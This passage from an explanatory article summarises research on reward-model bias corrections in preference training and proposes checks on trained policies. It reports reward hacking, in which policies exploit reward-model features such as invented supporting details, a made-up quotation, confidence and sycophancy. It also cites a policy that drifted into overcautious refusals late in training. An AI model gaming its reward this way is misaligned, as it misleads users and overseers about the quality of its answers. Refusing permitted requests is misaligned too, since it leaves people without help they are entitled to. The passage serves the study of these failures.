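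A policy may have many other features to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that tested 17 candidate features on the reward model they used for GRPO. The reward model gave higher scores for ten features that a language-model judge considered undesirable, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

Published work rarely checks for such shifts. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and found that none had enough evidence to show a successful mitigation, as they defined it. For five of the methods, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey team's own re-test. Another twelve papers reported better quality in trained or selected outputs but did not track the other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality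 of a policy's outputs. None measured confidence in those outputs.

The corrections may still have worked, since the survey shows only that evidence is missing. Twelve reports of better quality are some evidence that they did, and a developer may reasonably accept a slightly more confident model if it is also right more often. The GRPO experiment is the only case in which Lamparth and colleagues measured a harmful substitution from start to finish.

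### Checking the trained policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers test a correction by briefly training a policy against the corrected reward, or by using that reward for best-of-N selection. Developers would then compare the results with those from the original reward, measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. Because the outcome depends on the starting model, the researchers recommend testing at least two from different families. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores.

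This is like counting features throughout training, but it adds a comparison with a policy trained without the correction. The cost is modest for small models, since Lamparth and colleagues ran their experiments on a single rented GPU or through commercial APIs.

Such a check can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which another research group used the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues, and the policy's win rate still declined late in training. That group traced the decline to overcautious refusals, which a check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed.
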